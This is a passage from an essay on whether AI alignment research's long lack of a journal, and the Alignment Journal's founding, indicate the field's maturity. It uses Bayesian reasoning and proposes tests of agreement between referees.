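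Computer science also matured without making journals its main place to publish. Vardi urged a change for more than a decade and concluded that he had no effect. Complexity theorists, whose agreement on standards some alignment researchers envy, send their best new results to STOC and FOCS. But this shows only that a mature field need not *rely* on journals. Computer scientists have founded hundreds of them, and a complexity theorist who wants a long proof checked can choose among several, whereas an alignment theorist had no specialist journal before October 2026.

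The debate over the 2021 proposal for an alignment journal is better evidence that the field inherited its publishing norms from machine learning than that it was immature. Machine learning researchers could have made most of the same objections to a journal in their own subfields, such as that the arXiv and conferences are faster. The objection about timing concerned prestige and the number of senior professors in the field, which suggests social immaturity but has little to do with paradigms.

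However, machine learning researchers usually start a conference. Every subfield in the earlier list that did not found a journal founded a conference, but alignment researchers had neither for years. They held workshops, and ILIAD published its first small set of proceedings only after its 2024 meeting. The list leaves out subfields that started neither, so we cannot tell from it how unusual this was. But a preference for conferences cannot by itself explain why there was no archival alignment conference.

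This explanation also fits some alignment researchers much better than others. MIRI and the writers on LessWrong did much of the early theoretical work outside machine learning departments, and the mathematicians and philosophers who joined them came from fields that publish in journals. These researchers were less used to publishing at conferences, and conferences were least likely to accept their papers.

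### Other reasons to do without a journal

The Alignment Forum explains part of the theorists' behavior. Its founders thought the field was pre-paradigmatic, but they did not conclude that it was too early for a journal. They wanted the field to develop good standards and methods, and *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* explains that they expected a forum, with readers' ratings as a form of peer review, to help more than a journal would. This direct statement of the founders' intentions should count for more than guesses about the field's psychology. It shows that at least some of the people best placed to start a journal in 2018 considered it and preferred something faster.

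Many alignment researchers also had less need for academic credit, which probably meant that fewer people pushed for a journal. Of the four advisers the Alignment Journal first announced, two worked at Google DeepMind and one at the UK AI Security Institute, where researchers don't need journal articles to get tenure. This can't be the whole explanation, because company researchers publish eagerly at conferences, and two researchers at Google Brain founded *Distill*.

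A lack of public writing cannot have been the main obstacle to an alignment journal, since researchers posted more than two thousand pieces on the Alignment Forum in its first few years. But some work was kept private. MIRI announced in 2018 that it would not publish its new research by default, and AI companies have commercial and security reasons to hold back some of theirs. This secrecy reduces the supply of papers and makes it harder for outside referees to check those that do appear.

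A simpler explanation, which a LessWrong commenter had already suggested, is that the people who wanted a journal were too busy to run one until MacKinlay and Riedel took on the work.

### How much the absence counts

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, gives a way to put these considerations together:

posterior odds of immaturity = prior odds × P(no journal | immature) / P(no journal | mature)

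The prior odds are how likely someone thinks the field is to be immature, compared with mature, before considering whether it has a journal. P(no journal | immature) is the chance that an immature field of this kind would have no journal, and P(no journal | mature) is the same chance for a mature one. The lack of a journal is strong evidence only if the two chances are very different.

Suppose that, among fields like this one, 95% of immature ones and 80% of mature ones have no journal. The lack of a journal would then multiply the odds that the field was immature by 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19. Someone who began with even odds would end up 54% confident that the field was immature, and someone who began 80% confident would end up at 83%.

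These two percentages are illustrations, but the result does not depend much on the first one. Since no probability can exceed 1, the factor is at most 1 / P(no journal | mature). The absence could therefore even double the odds of immaturity only if at least half of mature fields had a journal.

Of the nine subfields that started a venue after 2010, six (67%) did not found a journal, which gives a rough estimate of the chance that a mature field has no journal. With so few cases, the true share could be very different. If the nine were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 30% to 93%. The share also drops to five in nine if the Reinforcement Learning Journal counts as a journal now that it accepts papers all year.

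| Chance that a mature field has no journal | Basis | Factor | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | Top of the confidence interval | 1.02 | 51% |
| 80% | Illustration | 1.19 | 54% |
| 67% | Six of nine subfields | 1.43 | 59% |
| 56% | Five of nine subfields | 1.71 | 63% |
| 30% | Bottom of the confidence interval | 3.17 | 76% |

The nine are not a random sample, and the list they come from probably overstates how common journals are, so a figure closer to 80% is reasonable. But nobody checked whether the nine were mature, and some were only a few years old. The count measures how often machine learning subfields in general start journals, which is only a stand-in for how often mature ones do.

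The 95% chance that an immature field has no journal may also be too high. Langley and colleagues started *Machine Learning* in 1986, before the field had agreed on its methods. Holst quotes the publisher of *AI Horizons* as encouraging "methodological pluralism," and the journal does not serve one particular research community. Sociologists and economists have had journals since the nineteenth century, yet Kuhn wrote in 1962 that it was still an open question which parts of social science had paradigms. If the chance were 85%, the factor would be only 1.06.

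Other causes weaken the evidence further, because a fast forum or a lack of volunteers can prevent a journal in a mature field as easily as in an immature one. Suppose the 95% and 80% figures don't account for these causes, and there was a 50% chance that these causes alone would have prevented a journal. The chance of having no journal would then be 1 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 97.5% for an immature field and 1 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 90% for a mature one, so the factor would fall to 1.08.

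Each further year without a journal added less evidence of immaturity than the year before, because the same obstacles persisted, including hiring practices, the convenience of the forum and the shortage of editors. If the factor for the first ten years was 1.19, the factor for all twenty would be 1.19 squared, or 1.41, if the second ten years were independent of the first. Because the obstacles were the same, the two decades were not independent, and the combined factor should be lower than 1.41.

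### Whether the new journal shows maturity

The same numbers also apply to the journal's founding. If 20% of mature fields and 5% of immature ones have a journal, then having one multiplies the odds of maturity by four, which would raise a 50% probability of maturity to 80%. On these numbers, the journal's existence is much stronger evidence of maturity than its absence was of immaturity.

That conclusion is too strong. It depends heavily on the 5% figure, and if 10% of immature fields had journals, the factor would be only two. It also assumes that the Alignment Journal came about the way journals usually do, but donors paid to start it and its founders wanted it to change the field. The launch post, *The Alignment Journal* (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026), sets out a "theory of change," an account of how the project is meant to achieve its aims, which includes the journal's effects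 on status. LessWrong lists the post under field-building, the work of attracting people to a field and creating institutions for it.

The founders had already written that they wanted editing, reviewing and publishing at the journal to be "credibly status-accruing," and Kuhn thought this kind of prestige had broken the old connection between journals and paradigms. Donors who want to build a field may be more willing to pay for a journal if the field lacks shared standards. In that case, the journal's founding could be as likely in an immature field as in a mature one, and would not be evidence of either.

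The journal's scope also fits poorly with the view that its founding was a sign of maturity. If agreement had produced the journal, we would expect it to serve the areas of alignment where researchers agree most. Interpretability is a good candidate, since many researchers use the same tools on the same models and can divide up the work. But the editors decline most interpretability findings and favor theory, including agent foundations, the area that *Pre-paradigmatic* uses as its main example. The journal seems to have appeared where researchers most lacked a venue. Grossberg founded *Neural Networks* for a similar reason.

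Mathematicians already agree on what a proof is, so two referees can check a theorem about agents without agreeing on whether it will make AI safe. A defender of the maturity reading could therefore argue that theory is easier to referee than it looks. That argument is fair as far as correctness goes, but agreeing on what counts as a proof doesn't tell referees whether a paper meets the journal's criterion of value.

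The journal's founding shows that eight senior editors with quite different backgrounds could agree on written acceptance criteria. This is modest evidence of shared standards, since people can agree on words such as "insight" and still apply them differently. Langley hoped in 1986 that a journal would help machine learning develop its standards, and a journal could also help alignment develop its own. If it does, the field will have matured partly because of the journal, and the founding date will be a poor guide to when the field matured.

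### What evidence would distinguish the explanations

Agreement among referees would be the most direct test of the field's maturity. In his postscript, Kuhn described the professional judgment of a scientific community as "relatively unanimous." The Alignment Journal could send the same papers to two separate groups of referees and compare their ratings. A fairer baseline than unanimity would be the NeurIPS experiments, in which the two committees' average scores had a correlation of between 0.55 and 0.6.

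The journal should record referees' ratings of correctness and value separately. If referees agreed about correctness but disagreed about value much more than machine learning reviewers do, the field would probably lack a shared idea of which problems matter. If they agreed on both about as much as NeurIPS reviewers do, it would be hard to argue that immaturity had made a journal impractical.

Fifty papers would give a standard error of roughly 0.1 for a correlation near 0.55, which is enough to distinguish it from 0.3 but not from 0.45. The editors would need to include some papers they would normally decline without review, so that the range of quality is not too narrow. At the founders' estimate of $3,000 per paper, the second set of reviews would cost about $150,000. Collecting fifty papers would also take some time, because only four were under review when the journal opened.

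An easier test, which could begin now, would be to collect the rejected alignment submissions from ICLR's public record and classify the reviewers' reasons. Some reviewers may have had no idea why anyone would study the problem, which would support the founders' complaint about missing expertise and suggest that the field needed its own venue for practical reasons. Others may have known the literature well and still rejected the paper's basic assumptions, as one would expect in an immature field. Many will have found bad experiments, which would support neither view. However, the collection would miss theorists who never submitted to ICLR, and they are the people the journal most wants to serve.

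Researchers could use citations to test whether alignment has rival schools. Groups that share a foundation should cite many of the same earlier results, while rival schools should mostly cite themselves. Researchers could also measure how much of each paper goes to defining basic terms and defending the choice of problem. Kuhn expected this part to shrink as a field matured, because authors could leave the foundations to textbooks. The length of an introduction also depends on the venue, so the best comparisons would be between papers by the same authors over several years, or between alignment papers and other theory papers from the same conference.

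The journal's future will also provide some evidence. If researchers with good alternatives keep sending it papers and reviewing for it after the early donors leave, that will show the field can sustain a journal. Its closure would be harder to interpret. *Distill* closed because its editors were exhausted, even though machine learning was widely considered a mature field at the time.
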